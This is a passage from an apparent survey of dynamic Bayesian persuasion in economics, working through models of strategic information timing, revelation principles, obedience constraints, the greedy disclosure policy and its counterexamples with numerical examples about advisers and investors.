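Ely's principal can use any message rule, but in a group of recent models the sender chooses only how often to report each state. Gundogan and Bastopcu (2025), in *Timely Information for Strategic Persuasion*, start from the fact that companies may not misrepresent their situation to investors but may sometimes lawfully delay disclosure. In their model, the state switches at random between good and bad, and every report is true. The sender reports at rate s in good times and at rate c in bad times, subject to the budget s + c ≤ R. The receiver either takes the latest report as the current state or ignores all reports and assumes that times are bad.

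Suppose a bad market turns good at rate 0.3 per month and a good one turns bad at rate 0.7, so the market is good 30 percent of the time, and the receiver cares equally about both kinds of mistake. If she follows the reports, she sometimes believes that a bad market is good, because no bad report has arrived since it turned. When she believes the market is good, the ratio of the time when she is wrong to the time when she is right is 0.7/(0.3 + c), for any s. Following the reports is worthwhile for her if this ratio is at most 1, so c has to be at least 0.4. The sender's best policy is to set c to 0.4 and use the rest of the budget for good news.

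With a budget of 2, there is then a 48 percent chance that the receiver believes the market is good. As the budget grows, this chance approaches 60 percent, the value of cav u at 0.3. She gains nothing from the reports, since she is right 70 percent of the time whether she follows them or not.

Like the delayed beep, this policy delays bad news as long as it can without the receiver ignoring the sender. But the delayed beep keeps the worker at her threshold at every moment, even though she learns from not hearing a beep, while the reporting policy satisfies the receiver only on average over the long run. Gundogan and Bastopcu (2026), in *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness*, acknowledge that silence is informative here, because reports are more frequent in one state than in the other. They also acknowledge that a receiver who updated her belief between reports would do at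 least as well and be harder to persuade.

With s = 1.6 and c = 0.4, a receiver who draws inferences from silence would stop believing in a good market after 0.78 months without a report. A bigger budget for good news makes this worse for the sender, because if good reports came almost continuously, a moment's silence would reveal the bad state. The ceiling of 60 percent therefore depends on the receiver ignoring silence, whereas Ely's worker draws every inference she can and the principal still reaches his limit.

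*Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) adds a second sender, who wants the receiver to think that the market is bad and who commits to his rates first. Reporting bad news at a low rate helps his opponent, who no longer has to supply those reports and can spend more on good news. If both have a budget of 2 and the second sender reports bad news at rate 0.4, the share of time in which the receiver believes the market is good rises from 48 to 50 percent. It falls below 48 percent only if his rate exceeds about 0.45, and at the full rate of 2 it is 30 percent. So he either says nothing or spends his whole budget on bad news. If he spends it all, the receiver is right 86 percent of the time instead of 70. With a single sender who had both budgets, that figure would still be 70 percent.

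## Which messages the sender needs

So far the adviser could use any messages he liked, such as a page about each venture or a score out of a hundred. In the running example he never needs more than two messages, "invest" and "don't invest". Economists call results of this type revelation principles. They show that whatever a sender can achieve with elaborate messages, he can also achieve with messages of a simple standard form. Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges both published general versions in 1986.

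### Recommendations in private

Suppose first that only the current receiver sees the message. The argument needs four assumptions about her.

- She acts once, so only this period's payoff matters to her.
- Her expected payoff from an action is the average of its payoffs in the different states, weighted by her belief.
- Before the message arrives, she knows nothing about the state that the sender doesn't also know.
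- Her payoff does not depend on what other receivers do.

Suppose an adviser uses three messages. He says "excellent" with probability 0.1, which raises the investor's belief to 0.9, "fair" with probability 0.3, which leads to 0.5, and "poor" with probability 0.6, which leads to 0.1. She invests after "excellent" and "fair". If he now says "invest" instead of "excellent" or "fair", her belief after "invest" is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5)/0.4 = 0.6, and she still invests. Under both rules, she invests with probability 0.4 and in the same ventures.

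For the general proof, let r(ω, a) be the receiver's payoff from action a in state ω. If she chooses a after message s, then a must be at least as good as any other action b:

Σ p(ω) π(s | ω) [r(ω, a) − r(ω, b)] ≥ 0, summing over the states.

(This is her expected gain under the posterior, multiplied by the probability of the message.) Now add up these inequalities over all the messages that lead her to choose a. The sum of π(s | ω) over those messages is the probability π(a | ω) that the new rule recommends a in state ω, so

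Σ p(ω) π(a | ω) [r(ω, a) − r(ω, b)] ≥ 0.

This obedience constraint holds for every recommended action a and every alternative b, so the receiver takes the action the sender recommends.

An investor who hears "invest" is willing to follow the advice if 0.3x − 0.7y ≥ 0, where x and y are the probabilities that the adviser says "invest" in the good and the bad state. The adviser maximises 0.3x + 0.7y subject to this constraint, and the solution is x = 1 and y = 3/7, the rule from the one-shot problem. The payoff and the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so he can solve much larger problems by linear programming. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (2021) uses this to compute the best policy against a receiver who only considers the present, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

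The same replacement works over many periods. The adviser keeps running the old policy in secret, works out which action each message would have led to, and sends only that action. Later investors never saw the old messages, so they lose no information, and everyone acts as before. The argument therefore covers models in which the receivers' actions change the state, such as the ride-hailing model of Iyer and colleagues. They add that the platform's recommendations need not depend on its past ones, because drivers followed those and the record of past actions already contains them.

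### Recommendations in public

If messages are public, merging two of them also changes what the next investor knows. In the market where a belief q drifts to 0.15 + 0.5q, she starts with a belief of 0.6 after "excellent" and 0.4 after "fair". If both messages become "invest", she starts with 0.45 in both cases.

The adviser benefits from this because he can get an investor who starts at a belief of 0.45 to invest with probability 0.9. An investor who starts at 0.6 invests for certain, and the adviser can get one who starts at 0.4 to invest with probability 0.8. Weighted by how often the two messages occur, the average is only 0.85.

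Renault and colleagues prove that merging never hurts him. Consider all the messages that lead to "invest", which produce beliefs qₛ with probabilities λₛ. Let Λ be their total probability and q̄ their average belief. The investor invests at q̄ because the beliefs at which she invests form a convex set, one that contains every average of its members. Today's payoff is therefore the same. The value of the future, V∘f, is concave, so

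Σ λₛ V(f(qₛ)) ≤ Λ V(f(q̄)).

The same holds for the messages that lead to "don't invest", so one message for each action is enough. If no message would get her to invest, the adviser may as well say nothing.

Another proof doesn't use concavity. Suppose the adviser replaces every message in every period with the recommendation it implies. Each investor then sees only the past recommendations and her own. She knows less than before, but the recommended action was best for her in every situation she might have been in under the old policy, so it is best on average. The adviser earns exactly what he earned before, even if investment changes the state.

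When the state moves on its own, concavity can make the merged policy strictly better, as in the example. The rule that the adviser should keep quiet when the investor would invest anyway also depends on concavity, so it may fail if investment changes the state.

### Announcing beliefs

Ely uses a different standard form, in which the sender tells the receiver what to believe. The sender can pool all histories that lead to the same belief, a result that *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) calls the "obfuscation principle."

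This works because the sender can replace each message in any policy with the probability it would lead to. For example, the adviser says "0.9" instead of "excellent". If several messages or histories led to 0.9, the average belief over all of them is also 0.9, so an investor who hears the number is right to believe it. The splitting lemma then gives the probability that the adviser must announce each number in each state.

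A belief announcement tells receivers more than a recommendation. Beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 both lead to the recommendation "invest", but if the sender announces the belief itself, the next investor can tell them apart. Announcements are a safer starting point when the sender's payoff changes with every small change in belief, as it does for Ely's monopolist, because the sender then has no small set of actions to recommend, and merging two beliefs into one message may change today's payoff.

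The monopolist still needs only two messages at a time. With two states, every point on the concave envelope lies either on the graph of the function or on a straight line between two points of the graph. With three states, the line becomes a triangle, and in general the sender never needs to induce more beliefs at once than there are states. The adviser in Renault and colleagues' model also needs only two messages, even with a hundred market conditions, because his investor has only two actions.

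All this relies on the second assumption in the list, that expected payoffs are averages over the states. An anxious investor might violate it. Say she keeps her shares when she is sure of the state, good or bad, but sells when she is unsure, because the uncertainty keeps her awake. If the adviser always tells her the truth, she keeps them. If he merges the two truthful messages into "keep your shares", she learns nothing, stays unsure and sells. Whitmeyer's *What it is to Obey* (2026) cites work by Murra-Anton and colleagues on when merging still works for receivers of this general type.

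### Receivers with information of their own

A receiver may know something that the sender does not. The clients in Lorecchio's model, for instance, have private signals about the asset. At a belief of 0.2, a client's choice depends on her signal, so the adviser cannot recommend the action that she will take.

The sender can recommend a plan, such as "invest only if your own signal is good". The merging argument applies to plans as it did to actions, except that the obedience constraint must hold separately for each signal the client might have. More possible signals mean more possible plans. With two signals and two actions there are four plans, although nobody would follow "invest only if your signal is bad". The best one-shot policy in Lorecchio's example uses two, "invest whatever your signal" and "invest only if your signal is good".

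The adviser could also ask the client for her signal before he advises her. He would then have to give her an incentive both to answer truthfully and to follow the advice.

### Receivers who affect each other

The fourth assumption fails when several receivers act at the same time and care about what the others do. Each receiver's action then depends on what she thinks the others have heard, so her belief about the state alone no longer predicts it. Ely extends his model to several agents for whom higher-order beliefs (beliefs about other people's beliefs) matter.

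His bank-run example shows how much the sender can gain by talking to people separately. A bank's condition changes at a random time, after one year on average, and there is a run once both of its depositors have withdrawn. Each withdraws when she thinks it more than 50 percent likely that the change has happened. If a public warning comes 0.69 years after the change, as in the email problem, both withdraw together, after 1.69 years on average.

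Ely keeps this warning for the first depositor. If the change comes later than 0.69 years, the second depositor hears of it at once. If it comes earlier, then the sooner it comes, the later she hears. After a change at 0.1 years, the first depositor hears at 0.79 years and the second at 2.35 years. After a change at 0.5 years, the first hears at 1.19 years and the second at 0.93 years.

Individually, each depositor is in the same position as under the public warning. Her warning comes after 1.69 years on average, and until then her belief never exceeds 0.5. But when one depositor is warned early, the other tends to be warned late. The run requires both warnings, so it happens after 2.10 years on average and never before 1.10 years.

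Recommendations are still enough in this example, but they may not be if the receivers can coordinate on an outcome the sender dislikes. Whitmeyer gives an example with two receivers, each of whom has a target action. One of them, picked at random, wants to choose her target whatever the other does. The other wants to choose hers if and only if the first does. If the sender tells them only their targets, neither knows which role she has. Averaged over the two roles, each receiver's payoff is 0 if both choose their targets or neither does, and −1 otherwise. Both obeying is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both disobeying. If the sender also reveals the roles, the receiver with the first role is certain to choose her target, and the other follows.

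Whitmeyer proves that recommendations are enough in every such game only if the designer can count on the agents to play the equilibrium the designer likes best. *Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) strengthens the obedience constraint to handle cautious agents. The designer puts the agents in an order, and each must be willing to follow her recommendation even if she expects only those before her to comply. For example, if a venture pays only when two people invest, the first in the order must be willing to invest even if she expects to be the only one.

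With one short-lived receiver at a time, the only such ambiguity is what she does when indifferent. This matters as little here as in the one-shot problem.

### A receiver who waits

A receiver who stays and looks ahead has more to consider than her current belief. In the simplest case, she still acts only once but chooses when. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong (2024), in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping*, show that the sender then needs only messages of the form "stop now and take this action" and says nothing until he sends one. The promise of information must make the receiver prefer waiting to acting at once on what she knows.

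In one example, a prosecutor wants a conviction but also wants the trial to last. Suppose the jury thinks the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and loses 0.05 by waiting. If it acquitted immediately, it would be right 70 percent of the time. Under the one-shot rule, the jury convicts 60 percent of the time but is still right only 70 percent of the time, so it won't wait. To make it wait, the prosecutor has to raise the jury's accuracy to 75 percent, which limits the conviction rate to 55 percent.

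### A receiver who comes back

If the same investor returns every period and looks ahead, the adviser can threaten to stop advising her when she ignores him. She may then follow advice that a short-lived investor would reject.

Recommendations still suffice, but the policy must also specify what happens after a player disobeys. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, build on Myerson and Forges to show that a mediator who recommends actions at every stage can reproduce anything players might do under any system of information. Only players who have obeyed so far need to be willing to obey.

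In their introductory example, player 1 chooses T or B, and player 2 then chooses L or R without seeing his choice. Both players earn 2 from T and L, and both earn 1 from B and R. Player 1 earns 3 and player 2 earns 0 from B and L. Player 2 always earns 1 from R. If the mediator gave all his instructions at the start, the only possible outcome would be B and R. But he can pick T or B with equal probability, tell player 1 to choose it, and then tell player 2 to choose L if player 1 obeyed and R if he didn't. Player 2 is willing to choose L because she expects (2 + 0)/2 = 1 from it, the same as from R. Player 1 earns 2.5 on average, and he obeys an instruction to choose T because he would earn only 1 if he disobeyed and player 2 chose R.

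For a sender who deals with a returning receiver, the harshest response to disobedience is silence, since she can always ignore information she doesn't want. Let G be her average discounted payoff from the next period on if she obeys, and G₀ her payoff if the sender never tells her anything again. She follows a recommendation to choose a if

(1 − δ) × (what she gives up today by choosing a) ≤ δ(G − G₀).

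For a short-lived receiver, the right-hand side is zero and the condition reduces to the earlier obedience constraint. With a long-lived receiver, the belief no longer fully summarizes the past, because two histories that end in the same belief may differ in what the sender has promised her. The Bellman equation must therefore track the promise as well.

*Learning to Design Information* (2026) shows that if the state is new every period and the number of periods is finite, the sender needs only one recommendation rule per period, along with silence after any disobedience. In general, though, the sender's problem is computationally hard. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* suggests designing the policy for a receiver who plans ahead but does not count on further advice. If the sender also threatens silence after disobedience, a far-sighted receiver responds in the same way,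 and the sender is guaranteed the same payoff.

### When promised information helps

The threat does not help the adviser in the running example. Suppose a new venture arrives every period, good with probability 0.3, and the investor discounts the future as the adviser does. She can get 0 by always staying out, so over the whole relationship her losses on bad ventures cannot exceed her gains on good ones. She can invest in good ventures at most 30 percent of the time, so she invests in bad ones at most 30 percent of the time, and the adviser again gets at most 0.6. If he talked her into an extra bad investment today and made up for it with better advice later, the better advice would cost him exactly the fee he gained.

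Ball (2023), in *Dynamic Information Provision*, notes that the solution in a 2015 draft of Ely's paper also stays the same if the receiver looks ahead. He attributes this to the receiver having only two actions.

Promises help when information benefits the receiver more than it hurts the sender. Suppose the adviser advises on two independent ventures every period, each good with probability 0.3. The investor can gain or lose 1 on the small venture and 10 on the large one, and the adviser gets a fee of 1 for each investment. With short-lived investors, the adviser earns 0.6 per venture on average, or 1.2 per period.

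With a returning investor and δ = 0.9, the adviser can do better. He always recommends the small venture, and he recommends the large one whenever it is good and in 36.5 percent of the bad cases. On average, the small venture costs her 0.4 per period and the large one earns her 0.444, for a net gain of 0.044. If she refuses the small venture today, she saves 0.4 but loses all future advice, which is also worth 0.4 to her, so she obeys. The adviser earns 1 + 0.556, or about 1.56 per period. He gives up a few fees on large ventures, where bad advice hurts her most, to get a fee on every small one.

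The same idea works when the state never changes. In *Contracting over persistent information* (2020), a principal wants an agent to take the same action as often as possible and can reward him only with information about the state. The principal may also reveal some information at the start, because this can make the agent more willing to follow the recommendations.

### Reports with a shrinking delay

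In Ball's model, the receiver's ideal action equals the state, a number that changes over time, and the sender's ideal action is higher by β. Each loses the square of the distance between the receiver's action and their own ideal. The sender sees the receiver's actions.

Ball begins with two periods. Suppose β is 3, the receiver's initial uncertainty about the state has variance 4, and the state then changes by a random amount with variance 1. Neither side discounts the second period. Two short-lived receivers would each choose their best estimate of the state, and the sender would do best to tell them everything, because he also benefits from a more accurate action. He would lose 9 in each period.

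A returning receiver will also choose her best estimate in the second period, because nothing comes after it. But in the first period the sender can ask her to overshoot by b and threaten to tell her nothing in the second period if she refuses. If her remaining uncertainty in the first period has variance v, his silence would raise her expected loss by v + 1, so she accepts any b with b² ≤ v + 1. The sender can ask for a larger b if he tells her less in the first period, but then her action is also less accurate.

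| Receivers and policy | Variance left in period 1 | Overshoot in period 1 | Sender's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-lived receivers, full information | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Returning receiver, full information | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Returning receiver, no information in period 1 | 4 | 2.24 | 13.6 |
| Returning receiver, best policy | 1.25 | 1.5 | 12.5 |

In the full model, time is continuous and has no end. Suppose the state moves like a random walk with variance σ² per unit of time, and both sides discount at rate r. A receiver with current uncertainty v who never hears from the sender again has an average discounted loss of v + σ²/r. Even if she knows the current state exactly, the sender can make her overshoot by up to σ/√r, because she depends on him to learn where the state goes next. With σ = 1 and r = 0.25, this limit is 2, so if β is below 2, the sender gets everything he wants by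 keeping her fully informed and threatening to stop sending messages.

If β is larger, Ball's sender starts by reporting the state with a delay. The delay shrinks over time and disappears at some finite date, after which the receiver always knows the state and overshoots by 2. Until then she is less certain, has more to lose from silence and overshoots by more. The sender reduces the delay because the promise of full information later motivates the receiver at every earlier moment. Ball compares this to employment contracts that put off rewards. Ely's delay for the second email also shrinks, but only to a fixed length, to keep the worker's belief at her threshold.

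### Information and money

In *Paying and Persuading*, Luo (2025) lets the sender pay the receiver as well as inform her, and both payments and messages can depend on anything that has happened. For any payoffs, discount rate and Markov state, there is an optimal contract in which he pays her only once he has committed to reveal the state in every later period. Before that point, he can always do at least as well by replacing a payment today with a promise of more information tomorrow, sometimes along with a payment then.

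Luo's example is a ride-hailing company that wants a driver to accept rides she would rather refuse. A new state is drawn every period. At first the company uses the one-shot persuasion rule and counts how often the driver takes rides that are bad for her. At a random time it promotes her, and from then on it shows her everything, lets her turn down bad rides without penalty, and pays her for the rest. Luo compares the two stages to the tiers of Uber's loyalty programme.

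A returning receiver can also remove the losses from beliefs that carry over between periods. With short-lived investors, these losses keep the adviser below his limit of 0.8 in the market where a good period never follows another good one. Luo proves that if the receiver looks ahead and discounting becomes negligible, the known upper bound for short-lived receivers becomes a lower bound. Without payments, the adviser in this market cannot get more than 0.8 from a patient investor either, since she can always stay out. He can therefore get as close to 0.8 as he likes.

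## The greedy policy and where it fails

The Bellman equation determines the adviser's best trade-off in principle, but it can be hard to solve, and Shaiderman points out that the explicit solutions so far cover only special Markov chains and payoffs. For short-lived investors who either invest or stay out, Renault and colleagues found that a simple rule, which they call the greedy policy, is often optimal. In every period, the adviser earns as much as he can from the current investor and tells her only what he must to do so.

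### The rule

The greedy adviser applies the one-shot rule to each investor, using only her starting belief. If she would invest at that belief, he says nothing. Otherwise, he splits it into one belief at which she invests and one at which she doesn't, making the first as likely as possible. In the running example, he moves any belief below 0.5 to either 0.5 or 0.

With more than one kind of bad market, he also has to choose which ones to recommend. Suppose the investor gains 2 in a good market, loses 1 in a weak one and loses 4 in a terrible one, and the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If he recommends every good market, she gains 0.6 on average, and he can recommend bad markets until her average loss from them reaches 0.6. Weak markets cost her least, so he recommends those first. Recommending all of them costs her 0.4. The remaining 0.2 covers a loss of 4 with probability 0.05, so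 he can recommend one in six terrible markets. In total, she invests with probability 0.75.

Given the investor's belief, the rule does not depend on δ or M, but the adviser still needs M to work out what the next investor will believe when she arrives.

A policy can maximise the current payoff in every period without being greedy. Take the market in which a belief moves halfway towards 0.3 each period, and an investor who starts at 0.9. The adviser could move her belief to 0.5 with probability 0.2 and to 1 with probability 0.8. She invests in both cases, so he loses nothing today. But tomorrow's investor then starts at 0.4 or 0.65, and she invests with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.96. If he had said nothing, she would have started at 0.6 and invested for certain. Both policies are myopic, but only silence is greedy. (Some authors use the word more loosely. *Persuading while Learning*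 applies it to any policy that persuades optimally in each period.)

By the Bellman equation, silence is always optimal when the investor would invest anyway, but other choices can also be optimal. Suppose the adviser moves the belief of 0.9 to 0.8 or 1 with equal probability. The next investor starts at 0.55 or 0.65 and invests either way. The one after her starts at 0.425 or 0.475 and invests with probability 0.85 or 0.95. The average is 0.9, the same as after two periods of silence.

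### The running example in a changing market

Now suppose the first investor starts at the stationary probability of 0.3. She invests with probability 0.6. The second investor starts at 0.4 if the first invested and at 0.15 if she didn't, so she invests with probability 0.8 or 0.3. Her overall probability of investing is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as the first investor's, and it is also 0.6 for everyone after her.

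If the previous investor invested, the adviser recommends two thirds of bad markets to the next one. If she stayed out, he recommends only about 18 percent of them, because the next investor is harder to convince. Investment therefore comes in runs. On average, five investors in a row invest, and then a little over three stay out.

If the first investor starts with a belief of 0.9, the adviser stays silent for two periods while the belief drifts to 0.6, and both investors invest. The third starts at 0.45, and the adviser sends his first message, which persuades her with probability 0.9. The fourth starts at 0.4 or 0.15 and invests with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. The payoffs of 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.75 equal the upper limits set by the drifted prior, so no policy can beat them in any period. With δ = 0.9, the adviser's total is 0.72, compared with 0.41 if he told the truth every time.

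### Two states

Renault and colleagues prove that with two states the greedy policy is optimal for every discount factor, starting belief and transition matrix. In Ely's delayed beep, for example, the computer is silent until the worker's belief reaches her threshold, then reveals just enough to keep her belief there.

The theorem also covers markets in which the adviser cannot reach the limits, such as the one where a good period never follows another good one. In that market, starting from the stationary belief of 0.4 with δ = 0.9, the greedy policy earns a total of 0.71, against a limit of 0.8. A more restrained policy would not earn more.

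To prove this kind of result, Renault and colleagues compute the greedy policy's payoff γ(p) from each starting belief p and check two properties.

- γ is concave.
- At any belief at which the investor would stay out, persuading her now earns at least as much as saying nothing today and starting the greedy policy tomorrow.

These properties imply that the greedy policy is optimal. Suppose the adviser departs from it for one period, moving the belief from p to various beliefs q, and then returns to it. If the investor invests at q, the adviser earns γ(q), because under the greedy policy he would also disclose nothing at q. If she doesn't invest, he earns δγ(f(q)), which is at most γ(q) by the second property. His expected payoff is therefore at most the average of γ(q), which is at most γ(p) because γ is concave. No one-period departure does better than the greedy policy, so γ solves the Bellman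 equation.

In the market where good periods never repeat, γ rises linearly from 0.64 at belief 0 to 0.73 at 0.5, then falls linearly to 0.68 at 1, so it is concave. At a belief of 0.4, persuading now is worth 0.71 and waiting a period is worth 0.64. A recommendation makes the next investor harder to persuade, but the resulting loss is always smaller than the fee.

The proof is shorter for the market in the running example because the greedy policy reaches the limit in every period. It is even shorter if the stationary belief is above 0.5 and the state tends to persist, because once one investor has invested, all later investors do too without hearing anything more.

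### More than two states

For three or more states, Renault and colleagues consider only markets that change through random shocks. In each period, with probability 1 − λ, a shock draws a new state from a fixed distribution, which may be the same state again. Otherwise the state stays the same. Without news, every belief moves the same fraction of the way towards the stationary distribution, as in the running example.

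In such a market, the greedy policy is optimal for any number of states if the first investor's belief is the stationary distribution. This is a natural starting belief when the adviser starts work long after the market began.

The three kinds of market from before show why. Let the stationary probabilities of good, weak and terrible be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and let λ be 0.5. The first investor invests with probability 0.75. If she hears "don't invest", she knows that the market is terrible. The second investor's starting probabilities are then 0.15, 0.2 and 0.65, and she invests with probability 0.375. If the first investor hears "invest", the second's starting probabilities are 0.35, 0.47 and 0.18, and she invests with probability 0.875. The second investor's overall probability of investing is 0.75 × 0.875 + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.75, the same as the first's.

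This works because the adviser recommends all good markets, all weak ones and some of the terrible ones to both of these second investors. As long as he does, the probability of investment is 1.5 times the probability of good plus 0.75 times the probability of weak. This formula is linear, so his average payoff equals the payoff at the average belief, which is the most he can get.

If good markets are too rare to make up for all the weak ones, he recommends only some weak markets and no terrible ones, and the probability of investment is instead three times the probability that the market is good. The beliefs at which the investor stays out fall into regions, depending on which bad state uses up her gains from good markets. A greedy message never moves a belief out of its region. Neither does the drift if the stationary distribution lies in the same region, so the greedy policy is optimal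 from every starting belief in that region.

From other starting beliefs, the greedy policy may be wrong at first, but some optimal policy eventually becomes greedy and stays so. Renault and colleagues show that outside the region of the stationary distribution, no optimal message moves the belief into that region or across it, so only the drift can take it there. Whatever the adviser says, the average belief approaches the stationary distribution. The actual belief therefore enters the region with at least some fixed positive probability over any sufficiently long stretch of periods, and is certain to enter it eventually. Renault and colleagues don't know whether there is a fixed date by which the switch to the greedy policy must have happened.

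### A market where waiting pays

Their counterexample also has a good, a weak and a terrible market. Say the investor gains 1 in a good market, loses 1 in a terrible one and loses 1/99 in a weak one. The gain from one good market then offsets the loss from one terrible market or from 99 weak ones. In each period, a good or terrible market turns weak with probability 0.5, and a weak market stays weak forever. The first investor thinks the market is good with probability 0.02 and terrible with probability 0.98. The discount factor is 0.9.

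The greedy adviser recommends all good markets and an equal number of terrible ones, so the first investor invests with probability 0.04. Without a recommendation, she learns that the market is terrible. A terrible market can only turn weak, so no later investor will invest either. Even if every later investor invested whenever the first one did, the adviser could not earn more than 0.04.

Suppose he says nothing in the first period instead. The second investor then starts with probabilities of 0.01 for good, 0.5 for weak and 0.49 for terrible, and he can send her one of two messages. The first, sent with probability 0.505, leads her to believe the market is good with probability 0.01 and otherwise weak, and she invests. The second, sent with probability 0.495, leads her to believe it is good with probability 0.01 and otherwise terrible, and she stays out. The second period has weight 0.09,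 so his expected payoff from this investor alone is 0.09 × 0.505, or about 0.045, which is more than the greedy policy can earn in all periods together.

The true gap is wider. Good markets die out, so the later investors under the greedy policy don't all invest, and the adviser's total is at most about 0.022. If he instead waits once, sends the message above and is greedy from the third period on, the probability of investment is 0, 0.505, 0.5 and 0.25 in the first four periods and halves each period after that. His total is then about 0.12.

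The number of good markets limits how many other markets the adviser can recommend. On the first day there are no weak markets, so the greedy policy uses each good market to recommend one terrible one. A day later, half of the terrible markets have become weak, and he can recommend 99 weak markets for every good one.

The best policy also isn't always to stay silent for a while and then send greedy messages. If the greedy message were optimal at any belief below 0.5 that mixes only good and terrible markets, it would be optimal at all such beliefs, including the first investor's 0.02, where waiting is better. If silence were optimal at all of them, the adviser's value would jump at 0.5, where the investor starts to invest. It can't jump, because the adviser can move a belief just below 0.5 to 0.5 with probability close to one. So at some of these beliefs the adviser should send a message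 other than the greedy one.

Renault and colleagues regard the example as fairly extreme, although the greedy policy still fails after small changes to the transition probabilities. They show that with three states, the policy is optimal from every starting belief if only one state is bad, or if two are bad but good markets are common enough in the long run to make up for all the weak ones. When good markets are rarer than that, as in the counterexample, the policy can fail only if the first investor's belief lies outside the region of the stationary distribution.

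The 2014 version of their paper adds that, even then, the greedy policy fails only if the adviser is very patient, the state is very persistent and the two bad states cost the investor nearly the same. They admit that they have no intuition for the last condition. These requirements do not fit their own counterexample, in which the state changes with probability 0.5, one loss is 99 times the other, and the greedy policy fails for any discount factor between 0 and 1 if the small loss is small enough. The reliable conditions are those on the stationary distribution and the starting belief.

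### More than two actions

The greedy policy can also fail with two states if the receiver has more than two actions. In *Markovian persuasion with two states*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues (2023) study a sender who always prefers higher beliefs. The sender's payoff rises in steps, and each step adds less relative to the increase in belief it requires. Their example is a wine seller whose customers buy more when they think the quality is high, and who gains less from each extra case. Periods are very short, so the sender can send a message at almost any moment.

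Suppose customers buy one case if the probability of good wine is at least 0.5 and two cases if it is at least 0.8. The seller earns 1 from one case and 1.2 from two, and discounts the future at 5 percent a year. The stationary probability of good wine is 0.3, and the gap between a belief and 0.3 closes at a rate of 0.5 a year.

At beliefs below 0.5, the best policy is the one-shot rule, which moves the belief to 0 or 0.5. Above 0.8, the seller says nothing. Between 0.5 and 0.8, a seller who cared only about today would move the belief to 0.5 or 0.8. The best policy in this range is instead to say nothing up to a cutoff, about 0.63 in this example, and to move higher beliefs to 0.63 or 0.8.

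Silence has an advantage here because it slows the fall in beliefs. If the seller says nothing, a belief of 0.8 takes 1.83 years to drift to 0.5. If she keeps splitting it between 0.8 and 0.5, it stays at 0.8 until it jumps to 0.5, after 1.2 years on average. Silence takes longer because the drift slows as the belief nears the stationary belief of 0.3, whereas splitting keeps the belief at 0.8, where the drift is fastest, until the jump. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that splitting is the faster way to move between any two beliefs on the same side of the stationary one, with or without discounting.

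Splitting earns more immediately because it sometimes sells a second case. It rarely does so just above 0.5, where the seller prefers the slower fall, and almost always does so just below 0.8, where she prefers the sale. The less patient she is, the closer the cutoff is to 0.5.

If the stationary belief were 0.9, beliefs below 0.8 would be rising, and the seller would want them to rise quickly. Splitting would then be faster and give a higher payoff, so the one-shot rule would be optimal at all those beliefs. In general, the best policy is myopic at beliefs below the stationary one and mixes silence and splitting on the steps above it. This policy is exactly optimal in continuous time and approximately optimal when periods are short.

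The loss from being myopic can be small. In the wine example, a seller who starts at a belief of 0.6 earns 0.651 under the best policy and 0.647 if she always splits between 0.5 and 0.8.

The seller skips any step that adds too little payoff for the belief it requires. If the customer has very many actions and the payoff becomes a smooth concave curve, the splits shrink to nothing and the seller never reveals anything. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues conjecture that if customers received outside news at random times, the cutoffs would be higher, so the seller would stay silent at more beliefs. They see no prospect of a similar solution for three or more states.

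### Silence first, truth later

The greedy policy takes the belief at which the receiver acts as given. If the receiver looks ahead, that belief depends on what she expects to hear later. Farhadi and Teneketzis (2020), in *Dynamic Information Design*, solve a case with such a receiver and a fixed number of periods. A state starts out good and at some point turns bad permanently. A detector, who has no information of her own, must declare when the change has happened. She loses 1 if she declares too early and c for every period she is late. The principal sees the state and wants her to wait as long as possible.

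The sender's best policy is to say nothing until a certain date, send one partly random message on that date, and report the truth in every period afterwards.

Suppose the state turns bad with probability 0.1 in each period, c is 0.1 and there are 50 periods. If the detector never hears anything, she declares in period 8, the first in which the bad state is more likely than not. If she always hears the truth, she waits 9.9 periods on average. Under the best policy the principal is silent for 14 periods. In period 15 he admits a bad state with probability 0.64, and from then on he is honest. She waits 16.5 periods on average.

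In period 14 she believes the state is bad with probability 0.75, but she still waits because declaring now risks a false alarm and she will soon learn the truth. The principal finds it hardest to keep her waiting in period 8, when she would declare if she expected no news. The principal chooses the date and probabilities of the random message to make her just willing to wait then.

Farhadi and Teneketzis contrast this with Ely's worker, who stops at a fixed belief regardless of what she expects to hear later. They also compare their policy with full disclosure, no disclosure and the best rule that stays the same in every period. In one set of examples, their policy improves on the best of these by up to 60 percent.

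The greedy policy, which is not among these benchmarks, does much better than they do. In the example with 50 periods, a greedy principal who treats 0.5 as the detector's threshold would say nothing for seven periods and then reveal just enough to hold her belief at 0.5. The detector would be willing to go along with this and would wait 16.46 periods on average, compared with 16.51 under the best policy. The principal doesn't discount, so he cares only about how long she waits in total. The greedy policy spreads the waiting over a longer time, and he loses only the small part that would have come after period 50.

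## Does patience help the sender?

A patient adviser gives more weight to later investors, whose beliefs depend on what he told the earlier ones. More patience never raises the adviser's payoff if the first investor starts at the stationary belief, but it can if the first investor starts at a different belief. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the starting belief usually stops mattering.

### Why the starting belief stops mattering

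If the first investor starts at belief p, the adviser can say nothing in that period. The belief then drifts to f(p), and the adviser can follow the best policy from there. Compared with starting at f(p), he loses at most one period's payoff, which has weight 1 − δ.

Starting from f(p), the sender can imitate the best policy from p, beginning with its second period. Under that policy, the second investor's posteriors average to f(p), so by the splitting lemma the sender can produce the same distribution of posteriors with his first message. Shaiderman concludes that V(p) and V(f(p)) differ by at most (1 − δ)/δ if payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

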